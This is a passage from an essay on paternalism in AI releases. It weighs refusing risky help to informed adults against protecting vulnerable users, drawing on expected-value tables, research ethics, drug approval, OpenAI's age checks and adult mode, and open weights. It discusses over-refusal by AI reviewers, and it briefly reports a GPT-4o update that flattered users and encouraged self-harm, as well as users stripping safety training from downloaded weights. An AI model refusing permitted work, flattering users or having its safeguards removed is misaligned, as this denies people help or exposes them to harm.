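If each informed user gains b = 1 and each uninformed user loses L = 30, the break-even share of informed users is 30/31, or about 96.8%. It would be 50% if the loss equaled the gain, and about 99% if the loss were 100 times the gain. A company can therefore know that most of its users are informed and still know very little about whether to release a dangerous capability.

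Small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Total gains | Total losses | Net result of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950,000 | 1,500,000 | −550,000 |
| 97% of users are informed | 970,000 | 900,000 | +70,000 |
| Uninformed users lose 18 units each | 950,000 | 900,000 | +50,000 |
| 2% of informed users gain 50 units each | 1,881,000 | 1,500,000 | +381,000 |

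The last row describes people like the pharmacist, who have no other treatment and so have much more to gain than a curious user. An average can easily obscure this difference. The row above it could describe a model that caps its doses. Nobody measures wellbeing this precisely, so a reviewer who wants to refuse can usually find a value of L that supports refusal. Reviewers should have to publish their estimates and say how large an error would change the decision.

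Withholding must also prevent the loss. If many careless users would get equally bad advice from another model, while careful users would obey the refusal, withholding could deprive the careful users of their benefit and protect few of the careless ones.

An informed user may object that no single person suffers the net loss of 550,000 units. Instead, 950,000 people who did everything the company asked go without something useful because 50,000 others would misuse it. Adding up units leaves out each of those 950,000 people's claim to run her own life.

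However, refusing to add up losses across people does not by itself settle the case in the pharmacist's favor. If the reviewer instead compares people one at a time, the reviewer might side with whoever has the most to lose. An uninformed user stands to lose 30 units and an ordinary informed user only 1, so the reviewer would protect the uninformed user even if 99% of people were informed. The pharmacist has a stronger claim than the ordinary informed user, because she may be losing her last chance of recovery.

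Her better argument is about who had a fair chance to avoid the harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a city that has to move hazardous waste. The city puts up fences and warns residents to stay away, but one curious man goes to look and breathes in the dust. Scanlon thinks the man cannot object to the project if the city did enough to protect him. A user who clicks past a clear warning about lethal doses is in a similar position, and it seems unfair to make the pharmacist bear the consequences of his carelessness. This reasoning does not apply to a user in the middle of a psychotic episode, who could not make use of the warning.

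The reviewer can also appeal to a user's own interests, without trading one person's loss against another's gain. People who are careful today may be feverish, frightened or drunk next year. If a user expects to be in the uninformed state on 5% of the occasions when she asks for such advice, with the same stakes, her expected result is 0.95 − 1.5, or −0.55 units per request. She might prefer a model that always refuses, for the same reason that some people keep no whisky in the house. This argument holds for a user who is typical of the million, but not for the pharmacist if her training keeps her chance of a serious misunderstanding below about 3.2%. The decision to bind herself in this way should also be hers.

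The case for refusing everyone depends mostly on the reviewer being unable to tell informed users from uninformed ones. Any practical way of screening out most uninformed users would weaken it.

### The precedent of research ethics committees

Committees that review medical studies have dealt with the same problem for decades. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, report that most regulations set no upper limit on the risks consenting adults may take in a study, but that most committees still reject some studies as too dangerous. They imagine a study in which ten volunteers each face a 50% chance of death for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. The expected benefits could outweigh the deaths if enough patients had the illness, but Segal and Wendler think the study would still be wrong.

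Miller and Wertheimer (2007), in *Facing up to Paternalism in Research Ethics*, argue that research review is thoroughly paternalistic and that bioethicists have failed to recognise this. They defend much of it as soft paternalism towards a group. Many volunteers misunderstand studies, for example by assuming that a doctor would only offer them a trial that was good for them. A committee approves a study before it knows who will enrol, so it cannot make an exception for volunteers who understand, and it restricts everyone to protect those who don't. Most people accept research review, and this defence of it uses the same reasoning as the million-user argument.

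Some critics say soft paternalism justifies too little. *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research* (2018) argues that research ethics committees also protect people from imprudent choices, including informed ones, and that justifying this protection requires hard paternalism. It bases the argument on fairness. On one reading, people differ in how prudently they choose, largely through luck, and limiting everyone's choices makes good choosers give up a little for the sake of bad ones.

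Other critics think it justifies too much. They argue that a competent volunteer knows best which risks are reasonable for her, so a committee should make sure that her consent is valid and then leave the decision to her. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (Pearce, 2026) also objects to ethics reviews whose delays cause far more deaths than the reviews prevent.

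Consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, as when she invites a guest into her home. Segal and Wendler argue that people have this power only to the extent that having it is in their interests. Because people make mistakes, they are better off unable to authorise someone else to enslave them or play Russian roulette with their heads. The few who might benefit from such a power would gain far less than those who used it by mistake would lose. Segal and Wendler also argue for similar limits on the basis of respect, since agreeing to torture someone at his request fails to take his basic interests seriously.

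Their argument has the same structure as the one about a million users, so an informed person can object to it in the same way. It also concerns what one person may do to another, since a researcher infects or cuts a volunteer, whereas the pharmacist would swallow the compound herself after a company told her the dose. Segal and Wendler accept that it may be disrespectful to stop people from taking risks that give their lives meaning, such as rock climbing. They would also allow kidney biopsies for research, which kill between 1 in 8,000 and 3 in 1,000 patients, because society lets people donate a kidney at a broadly similar risk.

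Human challenge trials are a good test of these views. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, often to see whether a vaccine works. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 such trials between 1980 and 2021. The review found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage among more than 15,000 participants. The dispute is about more dangerous trials that researchers might want to run in a future pandemic.

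Healthy volunteers have no illness to treat, so they are less likely to mistake a trial for treatment. The researchers meet them, explain the risks and can turn away anyone who seems confused. If nearly all the remaining volunteers are informed, soft paternalism towards the group gives little reason to cap the risk. Anyone who still wants a cap has to defend hard paternalism, a limit on consent, or something outside the volunteer's interests, such as public trust in medicine. Segal and Wendler find public trust an unstable basis, since a deadly trial would then be more acceptable if nobody heard about it.

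Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe three ways to set the limit. A committee can compare a trial with dangers that society already permits, such as living organ donation, for which estimates of the risk of death run from 0.03% to 0.5%. The bioethicist David Resnik proposes a ceiling of 1% on the chance of death or another serious harm. A committee can instead ask the affected community, although in one British survey the public was less willing than experts to let volunteers take part. Or it can set no ceiling and require that the benefits justify the risks. Under one such proposal, if a trial's risk of death is x%, where x is at least 1, the expected benefit to the population must be 1,000x² times the expected harm to participants. At a 10% risk of death, the benefit must be 100,000 times the harm.

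The philosopher Robert Steel rejects caps on research risk that exist to protect volunteers from their own poor choices. According to Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues, he thinks even a very dangerous study can treat its participants acceptably if its aims and selection process fit what those participants value. They add that requiring benefits to outweigh risks can also be paternalistic when a committee imposes the requirement for the volunteers' own good.

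This precedent supports an AI reviewer because a chatbot's users are far more numerous and more anonymous than a trial's volunteers, which strengthens the reason for a general rule. But it also undermines the reviewer's case, because most research limits apply to risks that volunteers take for other people's benefit. Doctors and committees accept much greater danger when a treatment might help the patient who takes it, and the pharmacist is trying to help herself.

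### Testing before sale

A drug regulator's power to refuse dangerous drugs also makes companies find out what their drugs do. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models this with a company and a regulator. Neither knows the product's true quality, but the company has the better estimate. The company can run tests whose results the regulator sees, and then apply for approval.

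Made-up numbers that fit the model can illustrate how it works. Suppose a strong product has succeeded in 4 of its first 10 uses and a weak one in 3 of 10. The regulator does not know which kind it has been offered, and approves only products it expects to succeed at least 41% of the time. Neither product would pass yet. One more success would bring the strong product to 5 out of 11, or 45%, but the weak one only to 4 out of 11, or 36%. The weak product would need two successes in a row to pass, with 5 out of 12, or just under 42%. A company that wants to sell either product therefore has to test it further, and buyers learn something from the results that they could not have found out alone.

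In Carpenter and colleagues' model, buyers who face less uncertainty try new products more readily and switch sooner to better ones, even if approval hardly improves average quality. A restriction on sales can therefore increase use. The researchers caution that they left out many of the costs of approval and that their model alone does not justify a new agency.

AI companies' customers are badly placed to judge quality. A pharmacist, for example, cannot run the thousands of test questions needed to measure how often a model makes a rare dosing error. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do*, from a 2024 report on lessons from drug regulation, stresses that review before sale requires the manufacturer to prove safety instead of leaving the public to discover harm. Such a review would make informed acceptance easier for the pharmacist, because she would have a measured error rate to accept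 or reject.

Opponents of approval can argue that the law could require tests and publication of the results without letting anyone forbid a sale. Flanigan's proposal to certify drugs without banning uncertified ones takes this approach. But in the model, companies test more when they cannot sell without approval, though large fines might have a similar effect. If the risk falls only on the user, this reasoning supports withholding a capability until someone has tested it, but not refusing it afterwards to an adult who has read the results and still wants it.

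Carpenter returned to the subject with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which defines approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a licence depend at least partly on the results. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, recommends that governments seriously consider such a system for frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful, and identify several ways in which simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly.

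Unlike a pill, an AI model can behave differently after approval if the developer updates it, rewrites its instructions or connects it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product that needs new tests.

Regulators also know much less about what to test for in AI models than in drugs. Drug trials measure outcomes that doctors chose in advance, such as deaths or heart attacks, but nobody can list all the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone reliably estimate their likelihood. The model by Carpenter and colleagues assumes that test results are unbiased, but AI test results can be misleading, as standard test results were for the warm-sounding models that Bengio and colleagues described.

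AI models can also harm people who have never used them, and a trial that measured only users' outcomes would miss this harm.

Finally, a drug company usually controls its product from development to labelling, but one firm may train an AI model, another retrain it and a third build it into an app. A regulator would have to decide which firm is responsible for testing the version the pharmacist uses.

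## Warnings, age checks and verified access

Under the rule for a million users, the reviewer could only release the advice to everyone or refuse everyone. A company that hosts its model can also warn people, make them wait, or check who they are and give only some of them access. Mill considered much the same problem in 1859 when he discussed the sale of poisons.

### How Mill would sell poison

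People buy poisons for useful purposes as well as for murder, so a rule meant to stop murderers also burdens other buyers. In *On Liberty*, Mill accepts a compulsory warning label because no buyer can want not to know that a bottle contains poison. He also accepts requiring sellers to keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what was sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. British law had required something similar for arsenic since 1851.

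Mill objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale of poison because that would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. A register of sales hardly hinders an honest buyer, but it makes a poisoner much easier to catch.

Mill's label is there so that the buyer knows the danger, and the register is meant to protect other people from her. Neither lets the seller refuse the sale for her own good. If the pharmacist asks for a dosing schedule, the equivalent of the label is a warning with the model's error rate, or a statement that nobody has measured it. A register would be little use for that request, since she is the person at risk. It would be more useful for her other request, to probe a hospital's computers, because the company could ask for the hospital's written permission and keep a copy.

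A register also reveals more now than it did in Mill's time, when a chemist's book might have shown that a Mrs Smith bought two ounces of arsenic for rats. A chat log could show the pharmacist's own diagnosis, her other medicines and how frightened she is.

Mill thought a man convicted of violence while drunk could face a restriction that applied only to him. A company can likewise remove a capability only from accounts that have misused it. Mill also held that people must be free to recommend anything others are free to do, but he hesitated when the adviser profits from the advice. He called liquor dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justified conditions on their trade. A company that earns more when a lonely man talks to its AI companion for longer has a similar interest.

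### Defaults that a user can switch off

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler (2003) defend a milder kind of intervention. They describe employers who enrol workers in a retirement plan unless they opt out. Far more workers save this way than when they have to sign up. The arrangement is paternalistic in their sense because it steers people towards what is good for them, and libertarian because it leaves them free to refuse. By Dworkin's stricter definition, many such measures, including warning labels, are not paternalistic, since they take away nobody's liberty.

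Sunstein and Thaler argue that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put some food first in the line, and customers tend to take more of whatever comes first, so she might as well put the fruit there. An AI company is in the same position. Most users never open the settings, so the company's default determines whether a companion chatbot tells them that it missed them.

*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a more restrained version of its chatbot, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. The columnist Mike Elgan argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that the launch shows OpenAI could switch off harmful features for adults too and chooses not to. As a compromise, a libertarian paternalist could suggest starting everyone on the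 restrained version and letting adults change it, so that the widower would get an affectionate companion only if he asked for one.

Critics object that defaults work partly because people do not notice them or cannot be bothered to change them. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who distinguish freedom from autonomy. A default leaves a person's options open, so it hardly affects her freedom, but it can reduce her control over her own deliberation, which is what they mean by autonomy. They think this loss of control may be more troubling than open force. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine knows what the state is doing to her, whereas someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message does not know he is being influenced.

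Sunstein (2018) replies in *Misconceptions about nudges* that most such measures are in plain view. He concedes that some work even though people don't know their purpose, but cites studies in which defaults still worked after people learned about them. Dworkin describes one such study, on end-of-life care, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

These findings mean that a company gains little by hiding a default. They are weaker evidence that people approve of the default, since someone can know about a setting and still not bother to change it. The company could also explain why it chose the default and why it expects the default to stick: "We turned this off because some users become dependent, and we know that most people leave settings alone." A user who keeps the default after reading that has at least had a fair chance to reject it.

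The company also has to make the setting easy to change. Sunstein and Thaler accept that their position gets closer to ordinary prohibition as opting out becomes harder. A switch on the first page of the settings leaves the choice to the widower. If he had to phone an office with limited opening hours, the company would in practice be refusing most people.

Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* describes the complaint of some paternalists that defaults and warnings make only small changes while people go on ruining their lives. Sunstein accepts bans where the evidence is very strong, and gives seat belts as an example. No evidence that strong exists for AI companions, so for now a cautious default is easier to defend than a ban.

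### Making people wait

Hausman and Welch object less to waiting periods, because they give people time to think without pushing them towards either answer. Since 1972, a US rule has given people who buy from door-to-door sellers three days to cancel. Sunstein and Thaler think such rules make most sense for decisions that people make rarely and in a highly emotional state. They also describe a longer procedure for American workers who give up the right to sue for age discrimination when they leave a job. The employer must advise them in writing to see a lawyer, give them at least 21 days to consider the agreement, and let them revoke it within 7 days of signing.

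Starting an intense companion is a rare decision that people may make when upset, so a right to cancel suits it well. The widower could get his money back within a month and have the company delete the companion's memories of him. The same right would not help the pharmacist once she had swallowed the compound, so any delay has to come before she sees the schedule. A day's delay is a small burden for someone with a chronic illness but could be a large one for someone getting worse by the hour.

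### What a screening test changes

Neither warnings nor delays keep anyone out. To do that, the company needs a test. In the example of a million users, releasing the advice to everyone did more harm than good because the 5% who misunderstood the risk lost so much. Suppose the company now asks each user to find a planted dosing error, and this test admits 95% of informed users and wrongly admits 10% of the others. The total gains and losses are:

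950,000 × 0.95 × 1 = 902,500

50,000 × 0.10 × 30 = 150,000

Release now does 752,500 units of net good, compared with a net loss of 550,000 without the test.

The general condition is simple. Let t be the share of informed users the test admits and f the share of the others it wrongly admits. With p, b and L as before, release does net good when

tpb > f(1 − p)L

Dividing both sides by t(1 − p)L gives

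f/t < pb/((1 − p)L)

The right-hand side is 950,000/1,500,000, or about 0.63. So release does net good as long as an uninformed user is less than 63% as likely to pass as an informed one. Even a fairly crude test might manage that, but the result changes with the error rates and the stakes:

| Test | Informed users admitted | Others admitted | Gains | Losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
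| None | 100% | 100% | 950,000 | 1,500,000 | −550,000 |
| Original test | 95% | 10% | 902,500 | 150,000 | +752,500 |
| Stricter test | 60% | 1% | 570,000 | 15,000 | +555,000 |
| Lax test | 99% | 70% | 940,500 | 1,050,000 | −109,500 |
| Original test, uninformed users lose 300 units each | 95% | 10% | 902,500 | 1,500,000 | −597,500 |

The stricter test protects 4,500 more uninformed people than the original but shuts out 332,500 more informed ones, so the total is worse. When an uninformed user stands to lose 300 units, the company needs a better test. A test that still admits 95% of informed users can wrongly admit only about 6% of uninformed ones.

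The original test turns away 45,000 uninformed people and 47,500 informed ones, so slightly more than half of those who fail understand the risk. The informed people need some way to try again, but retakes also give uninformed people more chances to pass by luck. If an uninformed user has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of getting in, which is just enough to make release do net harm again. A second attempt with a different kind of question, or a conversation with a trained person, would be safer than unlimited retakes.

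These figures also depend on the assumption that the uninformed people who pass are no more reckless than those who fail. The most desperate users may try hardest to pass, for example by getting another chatbot to find the planted error, and they may have the most to lose.

### What the checks cost people

A check burdens even the people who pass it. If every applicant lost three-quarters of a unit in time and privacy, those losses would use up nearly all of the 752,500 units. Most people would probably lose far less by typing in an answer. Proving one's identity before asking about a stigmatised illness is a greater burden, and some people would choose not to ask.

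OpenAI's age checks show how a company can reduce this burden. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), OpenAI announced that it would predict which accounts on its consumer plans probably belonged to people under 18. Android Authority reported that the system treats users as minors when it cannot tell their age. An adult whom it misjudges can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona may ask for an identity document, and in Italy may ask for both a selfie and a document. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of age.

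Adults who verify their age through Persona give OpenAI fairly little information, but they have to trust Persona with their faces. Age prediction spares most users this check, but it requires a company to analyse how people use their accounts, including people who would never have agreed to a check. Adults who have no identity documents, or whose faces the software misclassifies as too young, may be stuck in the teenage version. Mill similarly argued that taxes meant to discourage drinking amount to a prohibition for anyone who cannot afford the higher price.

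An age check also measures only age, so it excludes a sixteen-year-old who understands the risk and admits a forty-year-old who is having a psychotic episode.

Proof of profession is more relevant to dosing advice, but it has the drawback Mill saw in the doctor's certificate. If the company asks for a current licence, the retired pharmacist may fail, although she knows nearly as much as when she retired, while a dermatologist who has never heard of the compound would pass. The test with a planted error is therefore fairer for the dosing schedule, and probably more accurate. Proof of profession makes more sense when the danger is to other people. A hospital's security officer has an employer who can confirm her job and discipline her for abusing it, and a test with a planted error wouldn't show what she intends to do.

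All of these checks depend on the provider running the model, since someone who has downloaded the weights can simply leave the check out.

### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

The best-documented attempt to treat adults differently from minors is OpenAI's, which is unfinished. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company loosened its rules on sexual and violent content in February 2025, in what it called a move away from "AI paternalism". That October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. He called this one example of giving adults more freedom and said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". For teenagers, OpenAI would still put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust the age filter.

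Altman did not warn his own staff before he announced the plan for an erotic mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside wellbeing advisers only hours before the announcement. When it briefed them on the plan in January 2026, they objected unanimously, but OpenAI had already told them that it intended to go ahead. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts the number of advisers at eight. One of them warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

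OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. It began predicting users' ages in January, which Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) described as preparation for adult content. In early March OpenAI delayed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment.

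People inside and outside the company had given many reasons against the launch, and they concerned different people.

Some were about minors. The Journal reported that the age system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be up to 12 million children and teenagers, though not all of them would have looked for erotica. The Financial Times gave an error rate of about 10%, apparently for users in general. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The test in the million-user example had an error rate close to 12% and did a lot of net good. But in that example adults' gains can outweigh other people's losses, and few parents would accept a child's exposure to explicit chats for the sake of an adult's entertainment.

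Other reasons concerned the adults who would use the feature. The advisers feared unhealthy emotional dependence. According to The Decoder, staff worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and the loss of real relationships. These reasons are paternalistic, and even a perfect age check would not have addressed them. The research that OpenAI promised could be soft paternalism if its purpose is to let adults choose with better information. Evidence on ordinary companions is limited and mixed, so more research could be informative. But if the research has no end date, adults go without the feature just as they would if OpenAI had refused to release it.

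The other reasons for shelving the chatbot concerned OpenAI itself. The company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for what The Next Web quotes as a "relatively small upside". Staff doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, as AFP also reports in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*. Engineers also struggled to filter out scenes of incest and bestiality, which the models produced when trained on sexual material.

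The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. If so, adults lost the feature mainly for business reasons, and OpenAI did not have to decide whether they could be trusted with it. Nolan notes that competitors such as Musk's xAI already offered sexualised companions, so adults lost little and could go elsewhere, perhaps to a company with weaker safeguards.

As of early September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was using its age predictions to restrict access, moving suspected minors to the teenage version. In October the child-safety group Common Sense Media reported that some of that version's protections did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing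 Finds*). Sorting users correctly is therefore not enough, because the version for minors also has to be safe.

### Giving a model only to selected partners

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to large organisations including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this work.

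The partners' informed acceptance of the risk mattered little to the decision, because a tool that finds flaws in a web browser endangers everyone who uses the browser. Vetting the partners was more like running a background check for a job at a nuclear plant than getting a patient's consent, since Anthropic had to judge whether each partner would use the model for defence and keep it away from other people.

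Many people could complain about this arrangement. A private company that nobody had elected decided who would be first to look for security flaws in software used around the world. A regional hospital or a government in Africa may run the same software as JPMorgan Chase but not have the same chance to inspect its own systems. A competing bank could fairly ask why JPMorgan got a head start. Amazon and Google had invested heavily in Anthropic, which gave outsiders a reason to wonder how it chose who got early access.

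Anthropic's defenders can reply that every alternative was worse. A public release would have given the model to criminals on the same day as the people who fix software flaws, and if Anthropic had kept the model to itself, the flaws would have remained until someone else found them. The partners make software that billions of people use, so a repair to a browser or to Linux also protects a hospital that was not given access to the model. Defenders can add that a company does not normally have to sell its product to anyone who asks.

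This reply is a good defence of limiting access for a while, but a weaker defence of letting Anthropic alone choose the partners. The company could answer much of the complaint by letting other organisations apply, publishing its criteria and accepting independent appeals. The last two safeguards would also restrain a government reviewer. If officials chose the partners, the choice would have a public mandate, but the Cato Institute's worry about retaliation would apply to it as well.

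The case for a short list of approved partners also weakens with time. Once those partners have fixed the worst flaws and other developers' models can find the rest, excluding a regional hospital protects nobody and leaves the hospital with fewer tools than its potential attackers.

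## How downloadable weights change the consent argument

The case for letting the pharmacist have her dosing schedule assumed a hosted model, whose provider can treat her differently from a sixteen-year-old. In full, it runs:

1. The risk falls mainly on the pharmacist.
2. She understands the risk.
3. She accepts it voluntarily.
4. The company can help her without giving the same help to people who have not accepted the risk.
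5. Therefore nobody should stop the company from helping her for her own good.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer cannot recall weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. The NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights in 2024, points out that a website can delete a model, but people who already have it can still share it. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

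Users can also remove the safeguards. They can switch off separate filter programs, and they can undo a model's training to refuse by changing its weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that retraining a model on harmless material sometimes undoes this training by accident. They add that most people who want an unguarded model don't need any skill, because they can download one that somebody else has altered. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself.

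Nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model from one place. The developer will not notice that a user is in crisis, and if it finds a dangerous fault, its fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Other people may also have modified the model in ways that no reviewer has examined.

Hosted models have some of these problems too. Users get around filters, and a provider may know little about how apps use its model. But a provider that learns of a problem can still fix it for everyone.

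### Which premises survive

If the pharmacist runs a downloaded model at home and swallows the compound herself, the risk is as much her own as before. Publishing the model is different because it gives everyone else the capability too.

Someone who downloads a model to ask about an experimental compound may understand the risk better than she would with a hosted model. A provider can change a hosted model overnight, which makes earlier test results unreliable. Her own copy stays the same, so she can test it for as long as she likes, and a university can test an identical copy and publish the error rate. The results apply only to that version. She no longer depends on the company for this information, although few people may know the right answers to check the model against.

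Her acceptance of the risk is at least as voluntary with downloadable weights as it was before. If the widower downloaded his AI companion, no company could retune it to keep him subscribed. But he could still come to crave it, and no company would ask him after three months whether he wanted to continue.

The premise that a developer can help the pharmacist separately fails for downloadable weights, because publishing them makes them available to others too. Her informed acceptance of the risk is therefore a good reason to let her run a model she already has, but a much weaker reason to publish one.

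### From the developer to a fourteen-year-old

Suppose a developer publishes a model called Alder after testing 3,000 of its medical answers and training it to refuse dosing questions about unapproved drugs. It describes this work in a model card, the document that accompanies a published model. The developer knows more about Alder than anyone else, and the risks it accepts are to its own reputation and finances.

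The pharmacist downloads Alder, reads its model card and runs her own tests. She accepts the risk that the model's mistakes will damage her health. She also gives a copy to a programmer she knows from a patients' forum.

The programmer finds Alder cold and too ready to refuse. He retrains it to answer dosing questions in a kinder tone, tries a few dozen questions and likes the answers. He then uploads the result as Alder Warm with the original model card, which describes the model before he retrained it. He accepts a risk to himself that he has not measured. In the research that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, training models to sound warmer made them more prone to errors that standard tests did not reveal.

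A small company then builds a wellbeing app on Alder Warm. The company has read the card and believes the model refuses dangerous dosing questions. It accepts the risk of losing its investment.

The app's customers include a forty-year-old who sleeps badly and a fourteen-year-old who wants to lose weight. Both have seen a notice that answers may contain mistakes, and neither has heard of Alder. The adult has accepted the risk of an ordinary error, but not the risk of using a model whose safeguards somebody removed. The fourteen-year-old could not give informed acceptance even if the company told her everything.

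The pharmacist's consent does not count as consent from either of them. Someone who buys a car with weak brakes may decide to drive it on his own land. If the car later becomes a taxi, its passengers have not agreed to the risk, however carefully he inspected the brakes.

Real model cards often give a company less information than Alder's. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a card, but about a quarter of the models had no fields specifically about safety. Many safety sections gave only a general warning and described no tests or known failures. Developers rarely documented in a standard way which other models had shaped theirs, for example by generating its training data. More popular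 models were not better documented.

It may also be unclear who is responsible if the fourteen-year-old comes to harm. As Tse and colleagues describe the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Making Alder kinder and more willing to discuss doses might not meet that threshold.

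### A test at the point of download

A download site could require people to find a planted dosing error before they download Alder. In the example of a million users, this test changed a net loss of 550,000 units of wellbeing into a net gain of 752,500. It turned away 45,000 people who misunderstood the risk and 47,500 who understood it. Those people would have to pass the test or go without if the model were only hosted, but with published weights they can get a copy from someone who passed.

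Let r be the share of people turned away who find another copy. The informed people among them gain 47,500r units and the others lose 45,000 × 30r, or 1,350,000r. The net result is

752,500 + 47,500r − 1,350,000r = 752,500 − 1,302,500r

If a fifth of them find a copy, publication still has a net benefit of 492,000 units. The net benefit falls to zero when r, the share who find a copy, is about 0.58. If all of them find a copy, the net loss is 550,000 units, the same as with no test.

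So a test at the point of download can still help if other copies are hard to find or run. An app removes that difficulty and can also attract people who would never have downloaded a model. Suppose nobody who failed the test found another copy, but an app with no test brought in 60,000 new users, half of whom misunderstood the risk. The half who understood it would gain 30,000 units and the other half would lose 900,000, turning the total into a net loss of 117,500.

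Mistakes also last longer when a model's weights can be downloaded. Suppose a reviewer approves a release that does 550,000 units of net harm a year. If the model is hosted, a provider that notices after a month can withdraw it, which limits the harm to about 46,000 units. If the developer has published the weights, the harm may continue for as long as people use them. A reviewer should therefore want better evidence before approving the release of weights than before approving the same model as a hosted service.

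### What licences, hosting sites and app makers can enforce

Alder's developer could forbid anyone to offer the model to children. Only 21.2% of the models that Chae and colleagues examined had an acceptable use policy, and such policies can be hard to enforce. About 61% of the models had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. A separate policy that forbids some of those purposes conflicts with the licence. US courts have also been sceptical of terms behind a link when users had no real notice of them.

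Some developers write restrictions into the licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) quotes an interviewee who thought such licences could create a "false sense of security", because courts had not rigorously tested them. They probably work best against established companies, which are easy to find and have lawyers who read licences. The programmer who uploaded Alder Warm under a pseudonym has much less reason to fear enforcement.

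Hosting sites can check who downloads a model and remove dangerous versions. But according to research that Tse and colleagues cite, restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. The NTIA notes that legal takedown demands are more effective against large and heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Such demands would not work against a small model on the pharmacist's laptop.

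App makers can still do most of what a hosted provider can. The company behind the wellbeing app can check ages, add filters, watch for users in crisis and withdraw the product. It is also the only party in Alder's chain that deals with the fourteen-year-old. It should therefore test the version it sells and tell customers what it found, instead of relying on someone else's card for an earlier model.

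*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. This rule would leave the pharmacist free to experiment at home but make a company liable if it sold the same model to children and foreseeably harmed them. Its weakness is that liability usually comes after an injury, and the seller may be anonymous or abroad.

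### What people gain from having a copy

The pharmacist has to reveal her illness, her medicines and perhaps her identity to get her dosing schedule from a hosted model. If she runs the model on her own machine, the developer learns none of this. Hospitals and banks have similar reasons to keep records in-house, and a local model also works without a reliable internet connection.

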